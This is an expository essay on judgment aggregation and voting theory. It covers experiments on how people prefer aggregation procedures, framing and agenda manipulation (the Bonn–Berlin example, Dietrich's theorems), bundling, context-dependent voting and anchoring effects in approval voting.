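Three of the five workers prefer B to A, but worker 2 ranks B last and nobody ranks A last. Students chose A over B by 63 to 37 per cent, and almost nobody chose C. Ambuehl and Bernheim then made C unavailable. With the full rankings still displayed, 57 per cent chose A, which was not a statistically significant change. When they also deleted C from the rankings, 99 per cent chose B.

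The students thus broke Sen's alpha, the principle of consistent choice that removing an option a person did not choose should not change their choice. But a student can break it while following the same scoring rule throughout. With only two options, each worker gives one point to their favourite and none to the other, so every scoring rule agrees with majority vote. If researchers had shown people only two options at a time, they would have concluded that nearly everybody believes in majority rule.

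Bonnefon's participants may have behaved similarly. They followed different procedures on different questionnaires, but as a group they leaned each time towards the verdict that was better for the employee. In both cases, people seem to keep the same view about outcomes while switching between procedures that serve it. The cases differ in that the students were protecting the people whose preferences they were combining, whereas Bonnefon's employee had no vote.

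### Voters who would rather not give reasons

Only Sekiguchi seems to have followed up Bonnefon's question directly. In *Procedural preferences between majority and supermajority rules in judgment aggregation*, Sekiguchi showed members of a Japanese survey panel scenarios in which a group's judgments were inconsistent. The panel members evaluated the premise-based procedure, the conclusion-based procedure and a supermajority rule as ways to resolve the inconsistency.

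A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, for instance more than two-thirds, to accept or reject a statement. On Bonnefon's panel of seven, that means five votes. Competence and motivation each get only four votes, so the panel takes no position on either quality, but the five votes against the statement that combines them are enough to reject it.

With this threshold, the panel can never contradict itself about two qualities and their conjunction. If more than two-thirds of its members accepted each of "competent", "motivated" and "not both", fewer than a third would reject each statement, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person can do. The panel may reach no verdict, however, as would have happened if only four experts had rejected the whole statement.

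Sekiguchi found that people were more likely to favour the supermajority rule when it led to a different outcome from the other two procedures. Sekiguchi's interpretation is that people accept that majority rule is simpler but also recognise the value of a stricter rule. The finding would also make sense if respondents were looking mainly at outcomes, as Bonnefon's may have done. They would then have no reason to choose a more complicated rule that led to the same result as a simple one.

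In another questionnaire by the same researcher, participants were more likely to support a minority opinion that went against a prevailing social norm when the group used the conclusion-based procedure. The proposed explanation is that voters under this procedure give a verdict but not their reasons. For example, a panel member who thinks a popular colleague is unmotivated has to vote that he lacks motivation under a premise-based procedure. Under a conclusion-based one she can simply vote no, and the others may suppose that she doubts his competence.

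If that explanation is right, the procedure can change the ballots themselves. Comparisons of the two procedures usually assume that individual judgments stay fixed, and so does the result that a premise-based procedure never treats a candidate for an "and" requirement worse than a conclusion-based one. Some evaluators who privately think an unpopular candidate is both competent and motivated might vote for him on the whole statement but be reluctant to call him motivated in front of their colleagues. He could then do better under the conclusion-based procedure. A secret ballot on each element should weaken this effect, so comparing open and secret ballots would be a good test of the explanation.

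### What juries do and how jurors feel afterwards

Juries, which have to talk before they vote, face the same choice between elements and verdicts. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington distinguished evidence-driven deliberation, in which jurors work through the evidence before settling on a verdict, from verdict-driven deliberation, in which they start with the verdict. They and later researchers observed that most juries are verdict-driven. Jurors tend to enter the room with a provisional verdict and want to decide quickly.

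In Kameda's (1989) experiment, reported in *Effects of two procedural factors on group decision-making*, six-person mock juries discussed two civil cases. In one, the defendant was liable only if the evidence proved every legal criterion, and in the other a single criterion was enough. Some juries deliberated on each criterion separately and others on the verdict as a whole. Juries that considered each criterion separately found the defendant liable more often than the other juries in the case that required every criterion, and less often in the case that required only one.

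The difference is in the direction that the arithmetic of the two procedures predicts for fixed votes. Kameda's result also shows that the difference can survive discussion, in which jurors could have removed it by persuading one another. This gives power to whoever sets the order of discussion. A plaintiff whose case rests on several criteria should want a jury that takes them one at a time.

Kameda also varied whether a jury had to reach a majority or a unanimous verdict. The choice between the two was at issue in American courts in the 1980s. Moss, reviewing *Inside the Jury* for a law journal, described the twelve-member jury bound to unanimity as "fast becoming a relic of the common law". In Kameda's experiment the requirement had no significant effect on verdicts, but it affected how members responded afterwards, including whether they accepted the group's decision.

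In Kameda's main findings, the difference in jurors' acceptance came from whether the verdict required a majority or unanimity. One possible reason is that a majority verdict, unlike a unanimous one, can leave some jurors outvoted. The findings do not establish that jurors who work through the elements are more satisfied, though more thorough discussion might be expected to have that effect.

Even if deliberating by elements did leave jurors more satisfied, it would not follow that they would choose it. Jurors in a satisfaction study have usually experienced only one style and cannot compare it with the other. The habit of starting from the verdict also fits what Bonnefon's participants told him in 2007, when they generally rated the conclusion-based procedure simpler. People may reach for the simpler procedure and still be glad afterwards that someone made them use the other one. (The parallel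 between deliberation and voting is loose, because a verdict-driven jury may discuss every element and an evidence-driven one may end with a single vote on the verdict.)

### Comparing the designs

These researchers measured procedural preference in different ways, which makes their results hard to add together.

| Researchers | What participants chose or rated | What depended on it | Could they see the result when choosing? |
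|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon | Arguments for two verdicts | Nothing | Yes |
| Sekiguchi, supermajority survey | Three procedures | Nothing | Yes, the scenarios showed the conflict |
| Ambuehl and Bernheim | Outcomes for other people | Other people's tasks or donations | Yes |
| Grüner and colleagues | A voting threshold | Their own and their group's earnings | No |
| Kameda | A verdict, under an assigned procedure | A mock verdict | Not applicable |

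Participants in the first three studies had no personal stake in the outcome. Grüner and colleagues gave participants a stake but hid which side each person would be on, so the best rule for the group was also the best rule for each member. None of the five studies put people in the position of a real evaluator, who may have to work with the employee afterwards. Sekiguchi's survey on norms comes closest, and it suggests that behaviour in that position depends partly on a desire to conceal one's reasons.

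Whether people can see the result probably matters most. If they can, they may choose the result they want and accept whichever procedure produces it. Ambuehl and Bernheim deliberately showed people the results, because people asked to choose among abstract rules might reject an appealing rule once they learned what it implied. People who cannot see the result have to work out what a rule will do, and Grüner and colleagues found that they do this only moderately well, even when the gains and losses are set out for them. Bonnefon's design falls awkwardly between the two, because each argument for a procedure came with its verdict.

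People also differ in how familiar they are with the rules. Few of Ambuehl and Bernheim's students knew any theory. Among those asked, only 2 per cent could name the Borda rule from a description, although many chose as if they followed it. Ambuehl and Bernheim also mention an informal vote in which 22 experts on voting chose among 18 rules. Approval voting, which lets each voter approve any number of options, came first. Repeated elimination of the weakest candidate, as in the psychologists' presidential elections, came second, but fewer than 8 per cent of the students followed any rule of that kind. Unlike the students, the experts were judging rules for elections in which voters may misreport their preferences. The 2024 revision notes that principles that make manipulation difficult tend to produce outcomes that people find unappealing.

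The experiments give better evidence of stable views about outcomes than of stable preferences for any procedure. In more than one setting, people avoided leaving others with their last choice. But the studies do not show that people would stick with the premise-based or conclusion-based procedure under neutral wording, because no participant chose between the two without knowing the verdicts.

### No replication of the reversal

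The 2009 reversal appears to have no published replication. EconPapers lists four works that cite Bonnefon's paper, but as an economics index it may miss work in psychology. Sekiguchi cited the paper and asked related questions, but the two surveys varied the norms and the available procedures instead of swapping favourable labels for unfavourable ones. The experiments by Ambuehl and Bernheim and by Grüner and colleagues involved no logically connected statements, so they neither confirm nor contradict Bonnefon's result. The disease problem, by contrast, has been replicated in dozens of samples.

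A replication in which each person answered one questionnaire would remove the problem of order. It would need only about 150 people per wording for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 16-point shift in the "and" experiment. First reports often overstate an effect, however. If the true shift were eight points, the replication would need about 600 people per wording for the same chance, more than twice as many as took part in either of Bonnefon's 2009 experiments.

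## When rewording the issues changes the majority's verdict

Bonnefon's labels could affect a panel only if some of its members responded to them. But describing the same issues through a different set of ballot questions can change a panel's verdict even when every member keeps the same opinions and votes honestly.

### Three questions about two cities

In 1991 the German parliament debated whether it should move from Bonn to Berlin and whether the government should move too. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, imagine a committee of three deciding both questions, with each institution in one city or the other. Let *p* be "the parliament should move" and *q* be "the government should move". The real parliament also considered a motion against separating the two, so let *r* be "they should be in the same city". Since *r* is true exactly when *p*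 and *q* are both true or both false, the answers to any two of the questions determine the third.

| Member | *p*: parliament moves | *q*: government moves | *r*: same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the committee votes on *p* and *q*, it accepts both, and both institutions move. If it votes on *p* and *r*, it accepts *p* and rejects *r*, so the parliament moves and the government stays in Bonn. If it votes on *q* and *r*, the government moves without the parliament. Each ballot produces a complete and consistent decision, and each decision matches a different member's opinion. Apart from their negations, these are the only pairs of yes/no questions that can settle the matter.

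The majorities accept *p*, accept *q* and reject *r*, and no arrangement fits all three answers. Any two of the answers are consistent, so a committee that votes on only two questions deduces the third answer without noticing that a majority disagrees with it. The same can happen with Condorcet's cycle. A group that votes on A against B and B against C, then infers the result of A against C by transitivity, arrives at voter 1's ranking. If it voted on a different two of the three comparisons, it would arrive at voter 2's or voter 3's ranking.

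Even the doctrinal paradox depends on the choice of questions. Suppose the committee only needs to decide whether both institutions should move. One member in three thinks so, so a direct vote gives no, but a premise-based vote on *p* and *q* gives yes. Both institutions also move exactly when *p* and *r* are true, and a premise-based vote on those two gives no, as the direct vote does.

Negating every question, as in Bonnefon's matched questionnaires, does not change the majority's verdict. The verdict can change only when a new question combines old ones, as *r* does.

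If each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the four possible opinions, the probability that all three hold different ones is 24/64, or 0.375. When they do, the three ballots give three different results. This is four times as likely as a doctrinal paradox under the same assumption. If more than half of a group of any size hold the same complete opinion, as when two of three members agree completely, that opinion wins on every ballot.

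### Procedures that ignore the wording

Cariani and colleagues looked for aggregation procedures that give the same result under every equivalent wording. In their model, a group answers *k* logically independent yes/no questions, so there are 2ᵏ possible complete opinions. A rewording relabels these opinions. For example, when the committee replaces the questions (*p*, *q*) with (*p*, *r*), "yes, yes" and "yes, no" keep their labels, "no, yes" becomes "no, no", and "no, no" becomes "no, yes". A translation, written τ, is any one-to-one relabelling of the opinions. They prove that translations correspond exactly to the ways of rewriting statements that preserve the logical relations between them.

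A procedure *A* turns the members' opinions v₁, …, vₙ into a collective opinion. It is translation invariant if, for every translation and every profile,

τ(*A*(v₁, …, vₙ)) = *A*(τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ))

A voting rule passes this test if the group gets the same result whether it votes and then rewords the outcome or rewords the ballots and then votes. Majority voting on each question fails in the Bonn example. Voting first gives "yes, yes", which stays "yes, yes" after the rewording. Rewording the ballots first gives "yes, yes", "yes, no" and "no, no", so the majority answers "yes, no".

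The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Some philosophers proposed measuring how far a false theory is from the truth by counting the basic facts it gets wrong. David Miller objected in 1974 that the count depends on which facts the language treats as basic. If both institutions ought to move, someone who thinks that neither should makes two errors when the issues are *p* and *q*, but only one when they are *p* and *r*. The same objection applies to procedures that choose the consistent opinion nearest to the members' votes. Cariani and colleagues prove that the only distance that doesn't depend on wording treats any two different opinions as equally far apart.

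The paper gives three reasons for wanting translation invariance. First, if the result depends on the wording, a group has to settle the wording before it votes, and it may have no agreed way of doing so, or even a clear idea of what the argument would be about. Second, people can choose the wording strategically to influence the result. Third, some problems, such as the Bonn decision, have several descriptions that seem equally good. According to the paper, translation invariance is like treating all voters alike in that it is usually, but not always, desirable.

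Few procedures are translation invariant. If 2ᵏ is at least *n* + 2, they are exactly those the paper calls "sectarian". Such a procedure sorts members into groups with identical opinions and adopts the opinion of one group, chosen solely on the basis of who belongs with whom.

The proof first shows that the collective opinion must be one that some member holds. Suppose a procedure returns an opinion *w* that no member holds. With enough questions, there is another opinion *x* that no member holds either. A translation that swaps *w* and *x* leaves every ballot unchanged, so the procedure must return *w* again, but invariance requires it to return *x*. Second, if two profiles have the same pattern of agreement among members, some translation turns one into the other, so the same member's opinion must win in both.

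Invariance then conflicts with anonymity, the requirement to treat all voters alike. Suppose everyone holds a different opinion. The pattern of agreement is the same no matter who holds which opinion, so the procedure must always adopt the same person's opinion, say member 2's. If members 2 and 3 exchange ballots, the committee receives the same set of ballots but reaches a different decision.

The Bonn committee has only two questions and four possible opinions, one too few for the theorem to apply. An anonymous procedure can be translation invariant there. But when the three members hold three different opinions, nothing distinguishes any one member's opinion from the other two, so the procedure can only select the fourth opinion, that neither institution should move, which all three members reject.

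Cariani and colleagues still regard their theorem as good news, because they consider some sectarian procedures reasonable. Their example is a procedure that adopts the most common complete opinion and breaks ties in favour of the member who comes first on a list. They attribute the loss of anonymity to the need to break ties.

Besides the problem of ties, a procedure that adopts the most common full set of answers can overrule a large majority on a single statement. Suppose 101 people vote on eight statements. Three accept the first and agree about the other seven. The remaining 98 all reject the first, but no two of them give the same answers to the other seven. The three form the largest group, so the committee accepts a statement that 98 of its 101 members reject. Cariani and colleagues acknowledge that such procedures ignore how similar opinions are, and suggest applying them only to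 sets of closely related statements.

### Leaving the question open

The tie-breaking problem disappears if the group may remain undecided. In this more general model, a procedure can return several opinions, and the group accepts only the statements shared by all of them. Cariani and colleagues describe a version of approval voting that returns the most common complete opinion, or all the tied opinions if several are equally common. This procedure is anonymous and translation invariant.

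For the Bonn committee, this procedure returns all three opinions, so the committee decides only that at least one institution should move. If both institutions stay in Bonn because the committee is undecided, the result is the one outcome that all three members reject. The paper notes that some groups cannot leave a question open, and suggests that the answer to their problem may lie outside the theory.

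### Changing the agenda

A chair may be able to add or remove questions as well as reword them. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. He knows that two of the board's three members disagree, so he replaces the question with two others.

| Member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | Does growth imply rising prices? |
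|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The board accepts that the economy will grow and that growth implies rising prices, so it is committed to rising prices. Member 2 accepts the implication only because logicians count "if growth, then rising prices" as true when there is no growth, and a real economist might well reject it. But the result doesn't depend on this. If the chair instead asks whether the questions about growth and rising prices have the same answer, the votes are again yes, yes and no, and the case has the same structure as the Bonn example.

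Dietrich defines an agenda's scope as every statement whose truth follows from a complete set of answers to its questions. The ballot on *p* and *q* has the same scope as the ballot on *p* and *r*, so they are two wordings of the same problem. He distinguishes three kinds of agenda-insensitivity, each of which requires certain collective judgments to stay the same when the agenda changes but members' opinions don't.

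- *Basic* agenda-insensitivity covers statements that appear as questions on both agendas.
- *Full* agenda-insensitivity covers every statement in the scope of both, including those the group accepts only by implication.
- *Focal* agenda-insensitivity covers only the statements in both scopes that every member accepts.

If every possible ballot for the Bonn committee contains one or two of its three questions, majority voting satisfies basic and focal agenda-insensitivity. The majority's answer to *q* is the same on every ballot that includes *q*. But the answer the committee infers when *q* is missing changes, and only full agenda-insensitivity prohibits that.

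When an agenda has more than one issue, only two types of procedure can be fully agenda-insensitive: a dictatorship, which always adopts one particular person's opinion, and a constant procedure, which returns the same result whatever anyone thinks.

Basic agenda-insensitivity requires independence, the counterpart of Arrow's condition for judgments. The procedure that Cariani and colleagues favour, which adopts the most common complete opinion, lacks independence. Suppose seven people would vote four to three to buy a building, and the chair adds an unrelated question about repainting the office. The four who want to buy split evenly on repainting, while the three opponents all want it. The most common opinion is now "don't buy, repaint", so the purchase fails. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) proposes a weaker requirement than independence, that a group should be able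 to decide unrelated sets of issues separately and combine the results. Some known procedures meet this requirement, but adopting the most common complete opinion does not.

### Why one person ends up deciding

If a group adopts an opinion whenever all its members share it in full, focal agenda-insensitivity amounts to what Dietrich calls implicit consensus preservation. This means that if every member's opinion implies some statement, the group's opinion must imply it too, even if the statement was never on the ballot. Dietrich proves that implicit consensus preservation is the same as requiring the group to adopt the complete opinion of one of its members, who may be a different person each time.

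Majority voting can violate this requirement. Suppose a three-member committee may hire any number of three applicants, A, B and C. Member 1 would reject only A, member 2 only B, and member 3 only C. Each applicant wins by two votes to one, so the committee hires all three, although every member thinks it should reject somebody.

Dietrich's impossibility theorem applies to procedures that accept every combination of consistent and complete opinions and return a consistent and complete result. If such a procedure satisfies independence and implicit consensus preservation, it is a dictatorship on almost every agenda. Exceptions include agendas with at most two issues and nested agendas, in which each statement implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1 per cent", "by at most 2 per cent" and so on. Majority voting works in both cases.

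The example of the three applicants shows why the theorem holds. Independence means that the committee's decision on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement. A set of members is "winning" for a statement if the committee accepts the statement whenever exactly those members do.

The first step is to show that the same sets of members win for every statement. Suppose two statements, such as "hire A" and "hire B", could both be true or both be false. If members 1 and 2 accept both and member 3 rejects both, everyone agrees that the two statements have the same answer, so the committee must accept both or neither. Members 1 and 2 therefore win for one statement only if they win for the other. On any agenda that is not nested, links like this connect every statement to every other, including its own negation.

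Next, suppose that members 1 and 2 form a winning set, and so do members 1 and 3. In the hiring example, members 1 and 2 want C, and members 1 and 3 want B, so the committee hires both. But everyone agrees that it should reject somebody, so it must reject A. Only member 1 wants that, so member 1 alone is a winning set.

The other possibility is that one of those pairs, say members 1 and 2, does not win. The committee has to answer every question, so when those two disagree with member 3, member 3 wins alone. Either way, one person can decide every question alone. Dietrich also proves that a winning set still wins when people are added to it, so that person is a dictator. For larger groups, he uses the same argument to show that the overlap of any two winning sets also wins, and he repeats this until the overlap is a single person.

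The theorem matters only if independence and implicit consensus preservation are worth having, and both are open to dispute. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) ask why a panel's estimate of a country's output should ignore members' estimates of employment and productivity, when output is the product of the two. But they also prove that a procedure without independence gives some members an opportunity to influence the result by misreporting their opinions, so dropping independence protects the group from one kind of manipulation while exposing it to this one.

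Applied to rankings, implicit consensus preservation requires a group to rank an option second if every member does. Most of Ambuehl and Bernheim's students violated this when they chose, on behalf of five workers, the option that all five ranked second, in effect ranking it first. A group that wants this kind of compromise has a good reason to reject the condition.

### Descriptions that state the group's reasons

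The best reply to this is that logically equivalent descriptions are not always equally good. A judge in a contract case asks whether the contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. No lawyer would ask whether those two questions have the same answer, although logically that question could replace either of them. The judge's two questions are better because they ask about the reasons on which the law bases liability.

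Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, provides the legal basis for this reply. In his account, legal doctrine determines which issues a case raises and how the answers to them settle it. A court that votes issue by issue decides for the same kind of reasons as its individual judges. He criticises the standard theory for treating all statements alike, which discards the distinction between the issues and the case. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, formalises a similar idea by letting the collective judgment on a statement depend on judgments about the statements relevant to it.

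A privileged description can also help a group reach the truth. *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* concludes that the premise-based procedure is clearly better when the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons, although the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes more reliable when the reasons don't matter. The choice of premises also affects reliability. Suppose each of seven judges has an independent 0.7 probability of being right about each of *p* and *q*, and let *r* be the claim that *p* and *q* are both true or both false. A judge is right about *r* when right about both *p* and *q* or wrong about both, which has probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The majority is then right about *q* 87 per cent of the time but about *r* only 67 per cent of the time, so the judges should vote on *p* and *q*, the questions they actually considered.

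Cariani and colleagues answer that not every decision has a natural description, and the Bonn case supports them. One member may want the parliament in Berlin for historical reasons and the government in the same city for efficiency. That member's reasons are *p* and *r*, and the opinion that the government should move follows from them. Another may reach the same three answers by considering each institution separately. The two members look identical in a table of yeses and noes, and the committee has no single set of reasons to vote on.

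The reply therefore works for groups that commit to their reasons in advance, such as a court applying settled law or a firm that publishes its hiring criteria, but not for a committee that has to choose its questions as it goes along. It can also fail for courts. Mongin notes that a court must first decide which part of the law applies to a case, and a judge who can influence that decision also has some influence over the questions.

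### What an agenda-setter can do

Framing individual opinions works only if it changes how people respond, and most of Bonnefon's participants did not switch procedures. An agenda-setter who knows the members' opinions doesn't need to change their responses. The chair of the Bonn committee can use neutral wording and still make any member's opinion the outcome, even if all three members are immune to framing effects and an experiment would find no inconsistency in their answers.

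The chair can change the result only if members disagree in the right pattern. If a majority shares the same opinion on every issue, no choice of questions can defeat it. Members can also ask for a vote on the question the chair left out. If the central bank's board voted directly on whether prices will rise, the majority would say no, and everyone would see that the board's judgments conflict. The board would still have to decide which judgment to give up.

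An agenda-setter can also manipulate votes on logically unconnected issues by making people vote on several at once. Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013), in *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, assume that judges approve a bundle if they support at least half of the issues in it. In one example, two of five judges reject all three proposals, and each of the other three supports a different pair. Each proposal has only two supporters and would fail on its own, but the bundle passes by three votes to two.

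Bundling seems to work best on an evenly divided committee. If each judge agrees with the chair on each issue with probability one half, and there are enough issues, the chair can almost always bundle them in a way that wins everything. If the probability is any lower and the panel is large, the chair almost certainly cannot win even one issue by bundling. Research on majority cycles finds a similar contrast between exactly tied electorates and real ones.

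Bundles can also block popular proposals. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives an example with seven voters and nine issues in which everyone opposes the bundle, although seven of the issues each have majority support. If all issues matter equally, each voter supports four, the most they can support while still opposing the bundle. That gives 28 supporting votes, exactly enough for seven issues to get four votes each.

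## When a vote depends on the other options

The chair of the Bonn committee could choose the result by choosing the questions, without changing any member's opinions. A vote can also change because one option affects how voters judge another. People may think better of a candidate when the opponent is extreme, or turn down a good project because they have just seen a better one. Arrow's independence condition does not prevent this, because it restricts the voting procedure, not how voters judge the options.

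### Judging a candidate by the opponent

In the spatial theory of voting, which goes back to a 1929 paper by the economist Harold Hotelling, candidates and voters occupy points on a line from left to right, and each voter supports the nearest candidate. Callander and Wilson (2006), in *Context-dependent Voting*, proposed that voters also compare the candidates with each other. For two candidates, L and R, Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, write a voter's rating of L as

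rating of L = α × *d*(L) + δ × *c*(L, R)

The direct evaluation *d*(L) falls as L's platform gets further from the voter's position. The contextual evaluation *c*(L, R) is positive if L is closer to the voter than R, and negative if L is further away. The weights α and δ determine how much each evaluation matters, and setting δ to zero gives Hotelling's theory.

The contextual part has to meet three conditions. Whatever L gains from the comparison, R loses. L's bonus grows as R moves away from the voter. And a gap of a given size matters more when both candidates are close, so that a voter notices the difference between candidates 1 and 2 units away but hardly notices it at 99 and 100. One formula that meets all three is

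*c*(L, R) = R's distance / (R's distance + L's distance) − ½

If L is 1 unit from the voter and R is 2 units away, L's bonus is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. If R moves to 4 units away, the bonus rises to 0.30.

When two candidates differ only in position, context cannot change which one a voter prefers, because the nearer candidate does better on both parts of the rating. But it can change whether she votes at all. Suppose staying at home is worth zero to her, both weights are 1, and her direct evaluation of L, minus the trouble of voting, is −0.2. If R is at 2 units, L's rating is −0.03 and she stays at home. If R is at 4 units, L's rating is +0.10 and she votes for L, even though L has not changed.

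A third candidate can reverse a preference if the candidates also differ in some other way. Suppose that the voter's direct evaluation of R is 0.4 higher than that of L, because she thinks R is more honest, and that she adds up each candidate's comparisons with all the rivals. Comparing L with R narrows the gap by 0.33, so she still prefers R. Then T, whom she likes least, enters the race 4 units away. The comparison with T adds 0.30 to L and only 0.17 to R. L is now ahead by about 0.07, so she switches her vote from R to L.

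### The 1996 congressional election

Callander and Wilson tested their theory on data from the 1996 US congressional election. In two-candidate races, researchers have to look for context effects in turnout, because the theory predicts that people vote more often when they prefer one candidate by a wider margin. They reported a statistically significant effect on voting behaviour, including turnout. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, and a statistically significant effect can still change very few votes.

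Other theories predict the same pattern without any context effect. *The Political Consequences of Alienation-Based and Indifference-Based Voter Abstention* (Adams, Dow and Merrill, 2006) distinguishes people who abstain because both candidates are too far from them (alienation) from those who abstain because the candidates are too alike (indifference). In its model, a citizen votes for a candidate only if her rating of that candidate exceeds one threshold and the difference between her two ratings exceeds another. When R becomes more extreme, a voter close to L sees a bigger difference and is more likely to vote, even though her rating of L has not changed. Adams and colleagues fitted the model to surveys from the 1980, 1984 and 1988 presidential elections and found that alienation and indifference each led a significant number of people to abstain.

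An extreme opponent also gives people who vote to influence the outcome more reason to turn out, because a win for the worse candidate would be a disaster. Turnout could also be higher when candidates stand far apart if that makes voters more certain of their positions. Wilson (2003), in *Political Information, Institutions and Citizen Participation in American Politics*, estimated that reducing voters' uncertainty about where candidates stood would have raised turnout in the presidential elections from 1972 to 2000 by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

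Alienated voters could help to separate the effect of context from that of indifference. Under Adams and colleagues' rule, a voter who finds even the nearer candidate slightly too distant to be worth voting for stays at home however extreme the opponent becomes. Under Callander and Wilson's rule, a sufficiently extreme opponent can bring her out to vote. Total turnout would probably be a poor test, because Adams and colleagues found that it did not depend significantly on the candidates' platforms, although individuals' decisions did.

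### Two candidates, and vague ones

Callander and Wilson also modelled how candidates would behave if voters were context-dependent. In their 2006 model, exactly two candidates compete in equilibrium, and their different platforms deter anyone else from entering. This fits Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections to produce two-party systems, and the fact that the two parties seldom converge on the centre. Candidates have a motive to diverge because each one's supporters become keener as the opponent moves away.

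The pattern is weak evidence for the theory, because other models produce it too. In *Electoral Competition with Entry*, Callander had already derived two non-centrist parties and no further entry by assuming that parties compete in many districts at once. Most formal explanations of Duverger's law rely on strategic voting, in which people abandon candidates who cannot win. *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* explains the law with sincere voters and candidates who care about policy.

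The 2008 paper concerns vague candidates. Suppose L stands 1 unit from a voter, and R is equally likely to turn out to be at her position or 2 units away. R scores +0.50 in the comparison if R is at her position and −0.17 if R is 2 units away. The average is +0.17, so context favours R, the vague candidate. Her direct evaluation favours L, because with squared distances R's average penalty is 2 and L's is 1. She prefers R only if δ is more than three times α. Callander and Wilson show that if context matters enough to voters, candidates will be vague in equilibrium. This leaves voters worse off than they would be under rules that forced every candidate to be clear, even though each voter would be drawn to a vague one.

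### Approving one option at a time

Callander and Wilson's voters see all the candidates at once, but people using a website that lists projects for a city to fund usually see the options one after another. In Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model, each voter has a fixed ranking of the options and a threshold for which ones are acceptable. She approves an option if it is acceptable and better than everything she has approved so far, and she cannot withdraw an approval. The best option seen so far acts as an anchor, a reference point for judging later ones. The voter does not misreport her preferences to gain an advantage.

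Fioravanti and Terzopoulou illustrate this with five voters and two projects, *a* and *b*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *a*, voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer *b*, and everyone finds both acceptable. Under approval voting, the project with the most approvals wins.

| What voters see first | Voters 1 and 2 approve | Voters 3, 4 and 5 approve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees their favourite first | *a* | *b* | *b* wins 3–2 |
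| Everyone sees *a* first | *a* | *a* and *b* | *a* wins 5–3 |
| Everyone sees *b* first | *a* and *b* | *b* | *b* wins 5–2 |
| Each sees their favourite last | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | Tie, 5–5 |

When everyone sees *a* first, voters 3, 4 and 5 approve it because they have not yet seen anything better, and then approve *b* as well. Voters 1 and 2 reject *b* because they have already seen *a*, which they prefer. Project *a* wins although most voters prefer *b*, and nobody's ranking has changed.

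The ballots can also misrepresent voters' rankings. A voter who ranks three acceptable options *x*, *y*, *z* but sees them in the order *z*, *x*, *y* approves *z*, then *x*, and rejects *y*, even though she prefers *y* to *z*. Most theoretical work on approval voting assumes that sincere voters never approve one option while rejecting another they prefer.

### Why no approval rule is immune

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if it gives the same winners whatever order each voter sees the options in. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules based on approval ballots are constant ones, which return the same result no matter how anyone votes.

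The proof relies on how much the order in which a voter sees the options can change her ballot. She always approves her favourite, but someone who knows her ranking can make her ballot any set of acceptable options that includes it. To do this, they show her the other options in that set first, from worst to best, then her favourite, then everything else.

If a rule is not constant, there are two sets of ballots that give different results. Changing the first set into the second, one voter at a time, must change the result at some point. The voter at that point has two possible ballots that lead to different results. If the two ballots have an option in common, suppose that this option is her favourite and that she finds everything on both ballots acceptable. One presentation order then produces the first ballot and another produces the second, so the order decides the result.

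If the two ballots have no options in common, we can add a third ballot that approves every option on either. Since the first two give different results, the third must give a different result from at least one of them. It also shares options with both, so the same argument applies to it and whichever of the two gives a different result.

One voter with an anchoring bias is enough to make a vote vulnerable to the order of the options, provided that her ballot can be decisive. The proof changes the order only for that voter, which is easy on a website but impossible on a printed ballot. The five-voter example shows that approval voting is vulnerable even when everyone sees the same order, but the theorem does not establish this for every other rule.

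### Electorates that the order cannot affect

A rule that fails in general may still be safe for a particular electorate. An option's approvals can never fall below the number of voters who rank it first, or rise above the number who find it acceptable. Approval voting is therefore immune to order when one option has more first places than any rival has people who find it acceptable. In the example, *b* has three first places but all five voters accept *a*, so the result is open to influence. If only voters 1 and 2 found *a* acceptable, *b* would win in any order. (If several options tie for the most first places, the result is immune only if nobody else finds those options acceptable and every other option has fewer supporters.)

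The nomination rule, under which every option with at least one approval wins, is immune when every acceptable option is somebody's favourite. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou also found that only two kinds of electorate are safe under every rule that respects unanimity, meaning that when some options have everyone's approval, only those options can win. Either each voter finds only their favourite acceptable, or all voters share a favourite and it is the only option acceptable to all of them.

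The order therefore matters most when voters find many options acceptable. If each of a city's projects benefits one neighbourhood at the expense of the others, people will approve only their own and the order will not matter. If all the projects are acceptable to everybody, the order always matters under any rule that respects unanimity and declares a tie when everyone approves everything.

### What a planner needs to know

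A planner who controls the order and knows every voter's ranking can influence the result whenever the electorate is not immune. A real official or platform will know less. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou say that a planner with limited information can manipulate a rule if some order is safe. An order is safe if it does at least as well for the planner as any other under every set of voter preferences consistent with what the planner knows, and better under at least one.

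With no information, a planner cannot choose an order that is sure to avoid regret under approval voting or any other rule with the same two unanimity properties. Any order might present the options to each voter from worst to best, in which case everybody approves everything and all the options win. A small change to one voter's order would then produce fewer winners. With a different electorate, the planner's order produces the smaller set of winners, and another order would have let all the options win. A planner who prefers the smaller set will regret the choice in the first case, and one who wants all the options to win will regret it in the second.

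This protection is weaker than it sounds. The theorem holds only when there are at least three options. In a vote between *a* and *b*, a planner who favours *a* needs no information, because showing *a* first is always the best order for it. Everyone who finds *a* acceptable then approves it, while only those who prefer *b* approve *b*. With three or more options, putting *a* first still helps, but the planner cannot know the best order for the rest. That need not matter to a planner who will accept some risk.

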